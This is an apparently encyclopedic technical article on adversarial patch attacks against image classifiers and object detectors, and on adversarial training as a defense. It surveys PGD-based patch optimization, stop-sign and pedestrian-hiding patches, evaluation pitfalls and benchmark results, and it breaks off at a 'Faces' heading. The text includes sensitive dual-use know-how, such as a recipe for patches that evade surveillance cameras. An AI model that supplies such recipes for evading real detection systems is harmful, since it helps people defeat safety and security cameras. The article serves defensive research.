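# Adversarial training against patch attacks on image classifiers and object detectors

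## Patch attacks and the idea of training against them

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker may change freely to make a computer-vision model err. Outside the laboratory, it is usually a printed sticker or a sheet of cardboard that passers-by can plainly see but may take for graffiti. The attack can target image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and label each box. To defend either type of model with patch adversarial training, the developer repeatedly computes new patches against the current model, pastes them into the training images, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

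Patch attacks grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network get them wrong. Most early attacks changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call such changes Lp-bounded because their size, measured by a mathematical norm, stays under a small limit. The most common choice, the L∞ norm, limits the largest change to any single pixel, for instance to 8 levels on a 256-level brightness scale. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) instead limited the area changed, letting the attacker completely overwrite a small part of the image while leaving the rest alone.

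Brown and colleagues demonstrated the attack with a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a standard classifier, labeled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table, the same network labeled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. They suspected that because a photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, the network learns to pick out the most salient item, and that an optimized patch can be more salient than any real object. They did not test this directly.

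### The patched image

Let $x$ be the image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Let $m$ be a mask of the same shape, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let $d$ be the patch content. The patched image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot d,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A pixel of brightness 0.4 outside the patch stays at 0.4. If the same pixel lies under a patch whose value there is 0.9, it becomes 0.9, and nothing of the original remains.

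Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, applied this formula to CIFAR10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel color photographs in ten classes. Their patch measured 8 × 8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, which gives the attacker 192 numbers to choose across the three color channels. They kept the patch out of the central 10 × 10 pixels because training cannot fix failures caused by a patch covering the object.

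An attacker can optimize $d$ for one image or for many. An image-specific patch fits a single picture. A universal patch has to work on many, and anyone who prints a sticker needs a universal one, since the scene in front of the camera keeps changing. Brown and colleagues found theirs by maximizing an average:

$$\max_d\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(d,x,l,t))\big].$$

Here $A$ applies a random transformation $t$ (a rotation or change of scale) to the patch and pastes it into image $x$ at a random location $l$, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants, such as "toaster". Averaging over $x$ makes the patch universal, and averaging over $t$ and $l$ keeps it effective when it is rotated, resized or moved.

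Universal patches are somewhat weaker than image-specific ones. Rao and colleagues attacked a normally trained CIFAR10 network with both kinds and measured robust test error, the share of test images that a model misclassifies either as they are or under attack. The error reached 100% with image-specific patches and 74.8% with a universal patch. The comparison slightly favors the image-specific patches, which could cause any misclassification, while the universal patch had to push every image toward one chosen class. Still, the difference explains why Rao and colleagues trained on image-specific patches. They expected a model that withstands those to withstand universal ones too.

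### Projected gradient descent

Finding a good patch is an optimization problem. The attacker needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true label. Because neural networks are differentiable, the attacker can compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this information repeatedly. Rao and colleagues applied PGD to patches.

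1. Fill the patch with random values and choose where it goes.
2. Paste it into the image, run the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch pixels, and keep only its sign.
4. Raise each patch value by a small fixed step where the sign is positive, and lower it by the same step where it is negative.
5. Clip every value back into the range from 0 to 1.
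6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then keep the patch that produced the highest loss along the way.

For example, if a patch value is 0.98, the gradient is positive and the step is 0.05, the update gives 1.03, which is then clipped to 1. This clipping is the "projection" in projected gradient descent. The word "descent" comes from ordinary training, which lowers the loss, whereas the attacker raises it. The procedure for a faint change to the whole image is nearly the same, but it uses no mask, and the clipping keeps each pixel within a small limit around its original value.

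PGD climbs to a local peak in the loss, and another random start may lead to a higher one. Attackers therefore run it several times, and each run is called a "restart". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much restarts matter for L∞-bounded changes. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence covered only faint noise, and the finding holds less well for patches.

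### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard formulation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $y$ the true label, $L$ the loss, and $S$ the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximization searches for the change that hurts the current model most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. If the loss were small for every change in $S$, no attack within $S$ could succeed. In practice nobody can search all of $S$, so the guarantee depends on how well the inner search finds the worst change.

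In each training step, the program draws a batch of images and runs PGD on them with the weights fixed. It then holds the attacked images fixed and updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent. Changing the weights also changes which attack is worst, so this update might not lower the min-max objective. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient computed at the inner maximum does give a descent direction. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, because they are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

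The quality of the inner search mattered a good deal in their experiments. A simpler attack, which needs less computation, takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient. When they trained networks on these one-step examples with a large allowed change, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of inputs and showed no resistance to PGD.

For patches, Rao and colleagues wrote the objective with the patch formula in place of $x+\delta$, and added a second term:

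$$\min_w\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{m,d} L(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot d;\,w),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\,w),y)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $w$ its weights. The first term is the loss on patched images and the second is the loss on clean ones. Only half of the images in each batch carry a patch, so that the model keeps its accuracy on clean images. The maximum is over both the mask $m$ and the content $d$, so the attack can also search for the most damaging position.

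### What a detector outputs

Many of the patch defenses for detectors build on the YOLO family, whose name comes from the paper *You Only Look Once* (2015). These networks process the image in a single pass. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, describe the output of the version called YOLOv2. The network divides the image into a grid of 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For every box it outputs 85 numbers:

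- four for the position, width and height of the box;
- one for objectness, the network's confidence that the box contains an object at all;
- 80 class scores, one for each type of object it can name.

A box with objectness 0.8 and a "person" score of 0.9 has a final score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, then applies non-max suppression, which removes boxes that largely overlap with a higher-scoring one.

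This structure allows attacks that have no counterpart in classification. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object. The patch must push every box that covers the object below the threshold, wherever the object is in the frame and however large it appears. Eykholt and colleagues did this to stop signs by minimizing the highest stop-sign probability among all boxes. With a printed poster over the sign, YOLOv2 missed it in 85.6% of the frames of an indoor video and 72.5% of those of an outdoor one. They also made stickers that caused YOLOv2 to report stop signs where there were none, though they called those results preliminary. Later authors call this an appearing attack, and it could be used to flood a car's sign detector with false signs.

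Brown and colleagues expected that a detector would label a toaster patch in a scene as a toaster, but that the patch would not affect the detector's output for the rest of the scene. Hiding attacks mostly avoid this limit by placing the patch on the object to be hidden.

### Average precision

A detector's output for an image isn't simply right or wrong, so researchers score detectors by average precision. This metric relies on intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. For example, a predicted box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5. AP50, also written AP@0.5, counts a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

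Suppose a set of test images contains four people and the detector returns four boxes. We go through the boxes from most to least confident and, after each one, compute precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of the four people found so far).

| Confidence | Overlap with a true box | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
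| 0.90 | 0.70 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

For each quarter of recall, AP50 uses the best precision at that recall or higher. This is 1.00 for the first two quarters, 0.75 for the third, and 0 for the last, because the detector never finds the fourth person. AP50 is 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.69, usually reported as 69.

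If two of the people wear patches that make the boxes with confidence 0.95 and 0.50 vanish, one correct box and one false box remain, and AP50 drops to 25. If an appearing attack instead adds one phantom person with confidence 0.99, precision falls at every box below it in the list and AP50 drops to 48, although the detector still finds the same people.

The score depends on the variant of the scoring rule. In *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, Padilla, Netto and da Silva scored the same 24 detections at 24.56% with the method used above and 26.84% with an older one that samples precision at only eleven recall levels. A two-point gap between detectors in different papers may therefore come only from the scoring method.

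### Hiding people from YOLOv2

Stop signs all look alike, while people differ in clothing, build and pose. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, built a patch that hides people in general: a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square, held in front of the body. Their recipe became a standard test for detector defenses, often under the name AdvPatch. The optimizer changes the patch to minimize

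$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}.$$

The attack works by lowering $L_{obj}$, the highest objectness score that the detector outputs anywhere in the image. $L_{tv}$ is the total variation of the patch, which sums how much each pixel differs from the pixels below it and to its right. This term keeps color changes smooth and suppresses fine noise. The non-printability score $L_{nps}$ adds up, for every patch pixel, the distance to the nearest color that a common printer can produce. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which Thys and colleagues chose by trial, set the balance between the terms.

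To train the patch, they first ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians from the Inria dataset to get a box around each person. They pasted the current patch at a fixed position in every box and ran the detector again. Then they backpropagated the loss through the detector to the patch pixels, keeping the detector's weights frozen. Before each pasting, they randomly rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise, and varied its brightness and contrast. This produced a universal patch that tolerates some tilting of the cardboard, changes in light and poor camera quality. Because the boxes come from the detector, an attacker needs no labeled data and could optimize the patch on footage from the camera they want to evade.

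Thys and colleagues compared patches trained to minimize three different quantities, with the detector's threshold set at 0.4. Minimizing objectness cut the share of people detected from 100% to 26.46%. Minimizing the "person" score alone cut it to 77.58%, and minimizing the product of the two cut it to 39.31%. A patch of random noise cut it to 87.14%, so covering part of the body accounts for only a small part of the effect. Patches trained against the class score also tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labeled it as one.

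The clean score in this experiment is 100% by construction, because the detector's own clean detections served as the ground truth. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) still lists the resulting fall in person AP, from 100% to 25.5%, in its comparison of attacks. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) ran the same attack on YOLOv2 in *Adversarial YOLO* and measured a fall from 88.13% to 33.93%. The patch's designers reported that it worked best in the middle of the body, where they had placed it during optimization, and that it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different architecture. Newer patches of the same type remain effective. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wearing printed patches 24 cm square evaded detection, most reliably at distances of 1 to 1.5 meters.

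### Attacking the finished defense

A robustness score depends on the attack as well as the model. An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and a better attack can only lower the score. Evaluations therefore assume a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model's weights. They should also use an adaptive attack, which is designed against the model and its defense together. Testing a hardened detector with a patch optimized on plain YOLOv2 shows only whether that old patch still works.

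Even adaptive tests often miss a defense's weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and broke all of them at least in part without new techniques. Common faults in those evaluations were loss functions that did not track attack success, attacks that left out some component of the defense, and too few iterations.

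Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found much the same for detectors when they tested defenses that locate and remove patches. An adaptive attack easily broke SAC. LGS smooths regions with abrupt pixel changes, so an attacker can get past it with a smoother patch. PAD held up, which Zheng and colleagues attributed to its large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to use. That is a weak reason to trust PAD, because attackers have standard workarounds, such as replacing the awkward component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke was an activation function meant to deny attackers useful gradients.

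Adversarial training changes only the model's weights, so an attacker has no added component to get around. Running PGD on the finished model is therefore already an adaptive attack, and the remaining question is how much effort the attacker puts in. Rao and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR10 network on randomly placed patches, each optimized with 25 PGD steps, and then attacking it with randomly placed patches, using three restarts and increasing numbers of steps. The figures are robust test errors, so lower is better for the defender.

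| PGD steps | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained network | 96.9% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Network trained on patches | 16.4% | 16.7% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 37.9% | 57.2% |

Someone who stopped at 50 steps would have seen three nearly equal numbers, concluded that the attack had converged, and reported an error of about 17%, when the true figure is at least 57%. Testing on the normally trained network would not reveal the problem, because ten steps are already enough to break that network. Restarts also matter. At 100 steps, increasing them from 3 to 30 raised the adversarially trained network's error from 18.1% to 33.0%. For their main results, Rao and colleagues counted an image as robust only if it survived all 33 attempts, 30 with 100 steps and three with 1,000, and the same network's error was 60.9%.

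Faint-noise attacks level off much sooner than patch attacks. On the CIFAR10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD, accuracy was 50.0% under 7 steps and 45.8% under 20, and other settings made little further difference. A plausible reason is that a patch pixel can change all the way from black to white, while a pixel under an L∞ limit of 8 can change only slightly.

Tramèr and colleagues found that several defenses that their designers had combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The attack used in training had failed to find adversarial examples reliably, so the models were never trained on the inputs that a stronger attacker would later produce.

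## Training on faint whole-image noise, tested against patches

Most adversarial training uses faint noise spread over the whole image, and many ImageNet classifiers trained this way are free to download. If they also resisted patches, nobody would need to generate patches during training. Noise training usually helps a little against patches, but it sometimes does nothing, and in a few tests it did worse than no defense.

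### How much a patch changes an image

The L2 norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The 8 × 8 patch that Rao and colleagues used controls 192 of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 color image and can change each by up to 1. Noise with an L∞ limit of 8/255 can change all 3,072 values, but each by only about 0.031. The largest possible L2 sizes are

$$\text{patch: } \sqrt{192}\approx 13.9, \qquad \text{noise: } \tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.7.$$

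The patch reaches 13.9 only if it turns black pixels white or white pixels black. Over a mid-gray area, no value can move by more than 0.5, so the patch reaches at most 6.9, still four times the size of the noise. For a patch that covers a fraction $a$ of the image and noise with limit $\epsilon$, the ratio of the maximum patch change to the maximum noise change is $\sqrt{a}/\epsilon$ at any resolution. The two are equal when $a=\epsilon^2$, which here is about 0.1% of the image, or one pixel of a 32 × 32 picture.

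A noise-trained model has therefore never seen changes as large as those a patch makes, and a patch-trained model has never seen changes across the whole image at once, so neither kind of training implies robustness to the other attack. The difference in size between the two perturbations is smaller in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes and gives 192 for the patch and 96 for the noise. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) call L1 the standard norm closest to a limit on the number of changed pixels. They add that training under L1 limits converges slowly and that the resulting perturbations need not be sparse.

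The set of allowed noise patterns is convex, meaning that the average of two allowed patterns is also allowed, which makes it easier to search for a bad case. The set of allowed patches is not convex if the patch can go anywhere in the image. Averaging a patch in the left corner with one in the right corner gives two half-strength patches, which is not an allowed change. Once the position is fixed, the allowed patch contents form a convex set, and ordinary PGD applies.

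### Eyeglass frames and stop signs

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested noise-trained classifiers on two attacks that other researchers had already carried out with printed objects. One puts an adversarial pattern on the frames of glasses to fool face recognition, and the other puts small rectangular stickers on stop signs. Wu and colleagues simulated both attacks on digital images, with full access to each model.

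The face classifier distinguished ten people, and the eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of the pixels. The normally trained network was 98.9% accurate without an attack. Adversarial training used PGD noise with a limit of 4 or 8 on the 256-level scale; training with a limit of 16 failed to make progress. The best adversarially trained model, with a limit of 8, was less than 70% accurate on clean faces and less than 40% accurate under a strong eyeglass attack.

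Wu and colleagues also tried curriculum adversarial training, which starts with a noise limit of 4 and doubles it in stages up to 32. These models kept more of their clean accuracy but were far less robust to the glasses.

Randomized smoothing, a defense tested for comparison, classifies 1,000 copies of the image, each with fresh random noise added, and returns the most common answer. Its accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

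The results on stop signs were somewhat better. After 1,000 attack steps, the normally trained network recognized 25% of the signs, the best noise-trained network 42.5% and the smoothed one 62.5%. Training on adversarial rectangles, which the next section describes, reached 90.5%. The test set had only 40 signs, so the best noise-trained network recognized seven more than the normally trained one. Most of the other noise-trained versions beat the undefended network only marginally, if at all.

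A third test placed universal square patches, in the style of Brown and colleagues, at random positions. The table gives accuracy by the share of the image the patch covers. The noise-trained models went through the curriculum up to a limit of 16, and the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Task | Model | No patch | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Normal | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
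| Faces | Noise-trained | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% |
| Faces | Smoothed | 97.7% | 81.1% | 58.8% | 26.6% |
| Traffic signs | Normal | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 33.1% |
| Traffic signs | Noise-trained | 96.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 51.1% |
| Traffic signs | Smoothed | 95.4% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 48.8% |

On traffic signs, noise training helped at every patch size. On faces, it lowered accuracy by 32 points against the smallest patch and helped only against large ones, where accuracy was already poor. The drop could be a real loss of robustness, or the attack on the normal network could have been weak. Wu and colleagues optimized each face patch on just 27 images, which may be too few to make a universal patch that works well on new pictures if the network has erratic gradients.

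### Too hard to learn, or the wrong thing to learn

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for these failures. Training on noise might be so hard that the models never became robust to anything. Or the models might have learned to resist noise well, but noise was a poor substitute for stickers. To find out which was right, they attacked each model with the kind of noise it had trained on.

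The models did much better on that test. Under 20 steps of PGD with a limit of 8, the curriculum-trained face model kept 73.6% accuracy, while the normal one fell to 0%. On traffic signs the figures were 86.8% and 24.7%. A smoothed face model kept 83.0% under a change of L2 size 3, where the normal model kept 3.2%. The training had therefore protected the models against whole-image noise, and Wu and colleagues concluded that they did poorly against patches because patches differ from that noise.

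That seems right, but difficulty still matters because it blocks the obvious remedy of training on stronger noise. The eyeglass frames cover about 9,800 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 color image and can change it by up to 99 in L2 size, while the smoothing test went only up to 3. Ordinary adversarial training on faces already broke down at a limit of 16, and the stop-sign models trained at 32 misclassified more than 90% of clean signs.

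The same arithmetic may explain why smoothing did better on signs than on faces. A patch covering a given share of a 224 × 224 face image has seven times the L2 size of one covering the same share of a 32 × 32 sign image, but the smoothing noise per pixel was in the same range for both.

Robustness can also fail to carry over between perturbations other than patches. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformations, which warp the image slightly, transferred poorly to other attacks and sometimes made the model more vulnerable to them.

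### A larger test on ImageNet

The test on ten faces and 40 stop signs was small. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) compared a normal ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the ImageNet validation set. They pasted ready-made universal patches into images that each network had classified correctly and counted how often its answer changed.

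A patch meant to produce the answer "plate", covering 5% of the image at a random position, succeeded on 39% of images for the normal network and 36% for the hardened one. Hardening helped more against two other patches of the same size, reducing their success from 32% to 24% and from 33% to 21%. At 1.25% of the image, the "plate" patch succeeded 19% of the time on the normal network and 11% on the hardened one. Placing the larger "plate" patch over the main object, which a separate segmentation network located, raised its success on the hardened network to 39%.

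The danger is greater than these numbers show, because nobody optimized the patches against the hardened network. They came from a public collection chosen because its patches work on many networks. Some of the errors must also come from plain occlusion, which the comparison doesn't measure separately.

### Detectors hardened against noise

Results for detectors are better in some cases, but more confusing. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) introduced MTD, an early method for hardening them. For each object, MTD computes its training noise from either the loss for the box's label or the loss for its position, whichever is larger.

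Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, argued that MTD and its successors started with the wrong kind of backbone, the large network that extracts features from the image. Developers normally pretrain the backbone as an ImageNet classifier, and the earlier defenses introduced adversarial noise only while training the detector. Li, Chen and Hu started with a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet, then trained the whole detector on adversarial noise, using a learning rate ten times smaller for the backbone to preserve its robustness. On PASCAL VOC, with noise up to 8/255, this raised the AP50 of Faster R-CNN under attack from 19.0 to 32.2.

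Their recipe, later called AdvOD, was first tested against patches in *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used it as a baseline for a method that adds patches to the noise. The paper ran white-box attacks on three detectors that share the ResNet-50 backbone but differ in everything built on top of it. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, FCOS predicts boxes in one pass, and DN-DETR uses a transformer.

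The table gives AP50. The noise column comes from Li, Chen and Hu, who used the COCO dataset and a noise limit of 4/255. The "per-object patch" is a small patch optimized separately for each object in a COCO image, using 200 steps of PGD. The hiding patch is from Thys and colleagues and was tested on the Inria pedestrians. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are adversarial textures that cover most of a person's clothing. Li, Zhu and colleagues rendered them on a 3D figure.

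| Detector | Training | Noise | Per-object patch | Hiding patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Normal | 0.1 | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | AdvOD | 25.5 | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| FCOS | Normal | 1.4 | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | AdvOD | 25.2 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| DN-DETR | Normal | 0.2 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 27.7 | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

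On Faster R-CNN, noise training helped against every attack. It beat all ten purpose-built patch defenses in the comparison on both textures, where none of them scored above 6. On the hiding patch, Jedi, a defense that locates and removes patches, did better than noise training, scoring 64.4.

The other two detectors did not follow this pattern. Hardening lowered FCOS's AP50 under the hiding patch from 53.9 to 29.9, making it easier to fool. It raised DN-DETR's AP50 under the same patch from 2.4 to 23.5, but both textures still hid nearly everyone.

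The three hardened detectors score within 2.5 points of each other under noise, but range from 23.5 to 56.1 under the hiding patch. Li, Chen and Hu concluded from the noise results that the parts built on top of the backbone may matter little for robustness, but this does not extend to patches.

The recipe also lowers accuracy on clean images. On COCO, Faster R-CNN's AP50 fell from 62.2 to 49.3, and the other two detectors had similar drops. On the much easier Inria pedestrian dataset, Faster R-CNN lost only 0.3 points.

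### Why the results disagree

The adversarially pretrained backbone may explain why Faster R-CNN did so much better than the face and sign classifiers. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and Wu and colleagues had about 3,200 training images of faces and 3,500 of signs. AdvOD used all of ImageNet to pretrain its backbone and another 118,000 images from COCO to train the detector.

Li, Zhu and colleagues' results for MTD, which they trained without a robust backbone, make this less convincing. MTD scored 54.6 under the hiding patch and AdvOD scored 56.1, so nearly all of the gain on that attack came without the robust backbone. The backbone may matter more for clothing, where MTD scored 1.4 on AdvTexture and AdvOD scored 30.5. The two methods also compute their training noise differently, but Li, Chen and Hu compared MTD's kind of noise with noise from the ordinary detection loss, both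 on normal backbones, and found that scores under attack differed by only about a point.

The backbone can't explain the drop on FCOS either, because all three detectors use the same ResNet-50 and the same recipe. But the normal FCOS's score of 53.9 looks suspicious, because the same network fell to 17.6 under small per-object patches and to zero under textures. Thys and colleagues designed their patch to lower YOLOv2's objectness score, and FCOS has no such output. If the search for a hiding patch stalled on the normal FCOS, its true score under attack is lower than 53.9, and noise training did less harm than it appears.

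Li, Chen and Hu had already found that a weak attack can easily inflate a defense's score. AARD, a detector defense, had a reported AP50 of 41.5 under noise, but its AP50 fell to 0.7 when they reduced the PGD step size.

We could check this by testing the patch optimized on the hardened FCOS against the normal one. The transfer tests in *PBCAT* cover other pairs of models. In any case, 29.9 is an upper limit on the hardened FCOS's robustness.

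Noise training improved the classifier and the detector by similar amounts, although their results first appear further apart. The best noise-trained classifier gained 17.5 points on stop signs, and Faster R-CNN gained 18.8 under the hiding patch. Wu and colleagues emphasized how far the noise-trained model still was from its clean accuracy, while Li, Zhu and colleagues emphasized that noise training held up when most defenses made for patches did not.

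### What newer benchmarks leave out

Few recent evaluations of noise-trained detectors include patches. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared attacks on seven detectors and adversarially trained two of them, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. They found that training on a mixture of strong attacks with different goals made the detectors more robust than training on any single attack.

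All of those attacks alter the whole image. Winter and colleagues excluded patches because a patch is judged by its size, shape and realism, and no common scale relates these to the faintness of noise. They also excluded physical attacks, because lighting, printing and camera angle are hard to reproduce. These exclusions are sensible for a benchmark of faint noise, but they mean its rankings are little help to a buyer who wants to know how well a surveillance or driving system resists stickers.

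According to *LipSSD* (2026), adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack objective, one noise limit and one detection loss, which may limit how well it transfers to unseen attacks.

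## Training on adversarial rectangles for faces and traffic signs

Wu and colleagues concluded that models trained on faint noise did poorly against stickers because stickers look nothing like that noise. They therefore built a more sticker-like attack, which covers part of the image with an adversarial rectangle, and called training on it Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA).

### One rectangle, placed anywhere

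Adversarial eyeglass frames and stickers on a stop sign both hide part of the picture. Wu and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep the hidden area small, but can still choose its shape and position. They used a rectangle to stand in for all the possible shapes. In their rectangular occlusion attack (ROA), the attacker can place one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and change the pixels inside it almost freely.

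An L∞ limit applies inside the rectangle, but it is very loose. In the face experiments it was 127.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel that starts at mid-gray can reach either black or white.

The attack has no target class, so any misclassification counts as a success. Because a defender cannot know whether a real attacker wants a stop sign classified as a yield sign or a speed limit sign, training against any misclassification covers both cases.

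### First the position, then the content

The most thorough attack would run PGD at every possible position and keep the worst result. Moving a 70 × 70 rectangle five pixels at a time across a 224 × 224 image would require 961 full PGD runs per training image. Wu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the rectangle's position before optimizing its content.

1. Paste a plain mid-gray rectangle into the top left corner of the image and compute the loss.
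2. Move the rectangle by a fixed stride, 5 pixels for faces and 2 for traffic signs, and compute the loss again.
3. After covering the whole image, keep the position with the highest loss.
4. Hold that position fixed and run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle.

This needs only one PGD run per image, but it still sends the image through the network hundreds of times. A faster version uses the gradient to narrow down the positions. A single backward pass shows how strongly the loss reacts to each pixel $i$, and the program scores each candidate rectangle $R$ by

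$$s(R)=\sum_{i\in R}(\nabla L_i)^2.$$

It then tries the gray rectangle only at the $C$ positions with the highest scores, where $C$ is 30 for faces and 10 for signs.

Both versions can miss the worst position. Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, argue that the best position for a gray rectangle may not be the best one for the optimized pattern. A gray rectangle hurts the network by hiding something it needs, whereas an optimized patch can also attract the network's attention. The toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues lay on the table without covering the banana. A gray rectangle in the same place would probably have changed the loss very little, so the search would not have chosen that position. Gradient scores add a further error because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and the rectangle changes the image too much for that to be accurate.

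Li and Ji compared the two-step search with their own attack, in which a generator network picks the patch's position and content together. They ran both on a normally trained network that recognizes ten people. With patches covering 2% of the image, the joint attack fooled the network on 76.4% of images, the exhaustive gray search on 64.5% and the gradient-guided search on 62.3%. At 10%, about the size of the face rectangles in DOA, all three attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. These results are weak evidence that the two-step search chooses positions well, because the generator's patches succeeded 96.5% of the time at that size even in random positions. A poor choice of position would matter more on a network that already resists most patches.

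### Stop signs

The traffic-sign network was small, with three convolutional layers, and sorted 32 × 32 pixel images into 16 types of sign. Wu and colleagues trained it for five epochs (passes through the training data) on rectangles of 7 × 7 or 10 × 5 pixels, each about 5% of the image. They then ran the sticker attack for up to 1,000 steps on the same 40 stop signs as before.

The best network, trained with 7 × 7 squares, the exhaustive search and 30 PGD steps, recognized 90.5% of the attacked signs. A network trained the same way but with the gradient-guided search recognized 84%, and the normally trained network recognized 25%. Both adversarially trained networks recognized every clean stop sign. On clean signs of all 16 types, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 92.5% with the exhaustive search and to 95.8% with the gradient-guided search.

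These are the best of sixteen settings. The table gives the accuracy on attacked stop signs for all sixteen, by the number of PGD steps during training.

| Training rectangle | Position search | 7 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 5 | Exhaustive | 71% | 85% | 82.5% | 73.5% |
| 10 × 5 | Gradient-guided | 78% | 80.5% | 81% | 81.5% |
| 7 × 7 | Exhaustive | 85% | 79% | 90.5% | 88.5% |
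| 7 × 7 | Gradient-guided | 79.5% | 83% | 84% | 81.5% |

The exhaustive search averages 81.9% over its eight settings and the gradient-guided search averages 81.1%, so the advantage of the slower search nearly disappears. The exhaustive search also has lower average accuracy on clean signs, at 94.5% against 96.4%. More PGD steps don't reliably help. With the exhaustive search and the 10 × 5 rectangle, going from 20 steps to 50 lowered accuracy by 11.5 points.

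Much of this variation is probably chance. Getting 36 of 40 signs right is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 77% and 96%, and the gap between 90.5% and 84% is fewer than three signs. The improvement over other methods is much larger. Even the worst setting, at 71%, beat randomized smoothing, the best conventional defense, at 62.5%.

A test set made up only of stop signs would also give a high score to a network that tends to predict "stop" whenever something hides part of a sign. Wu and colleagues tested universal patches on the other types of sign as well, and the results suggest that this bias explains at most a small part of the gain. With a patch covering 10% of the image, the 7 × 7 network with the gradient-guided search kept 88.4% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the normal network. With a 20% patch, the accuracies were 72.3% and 33.1%.

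### Faces

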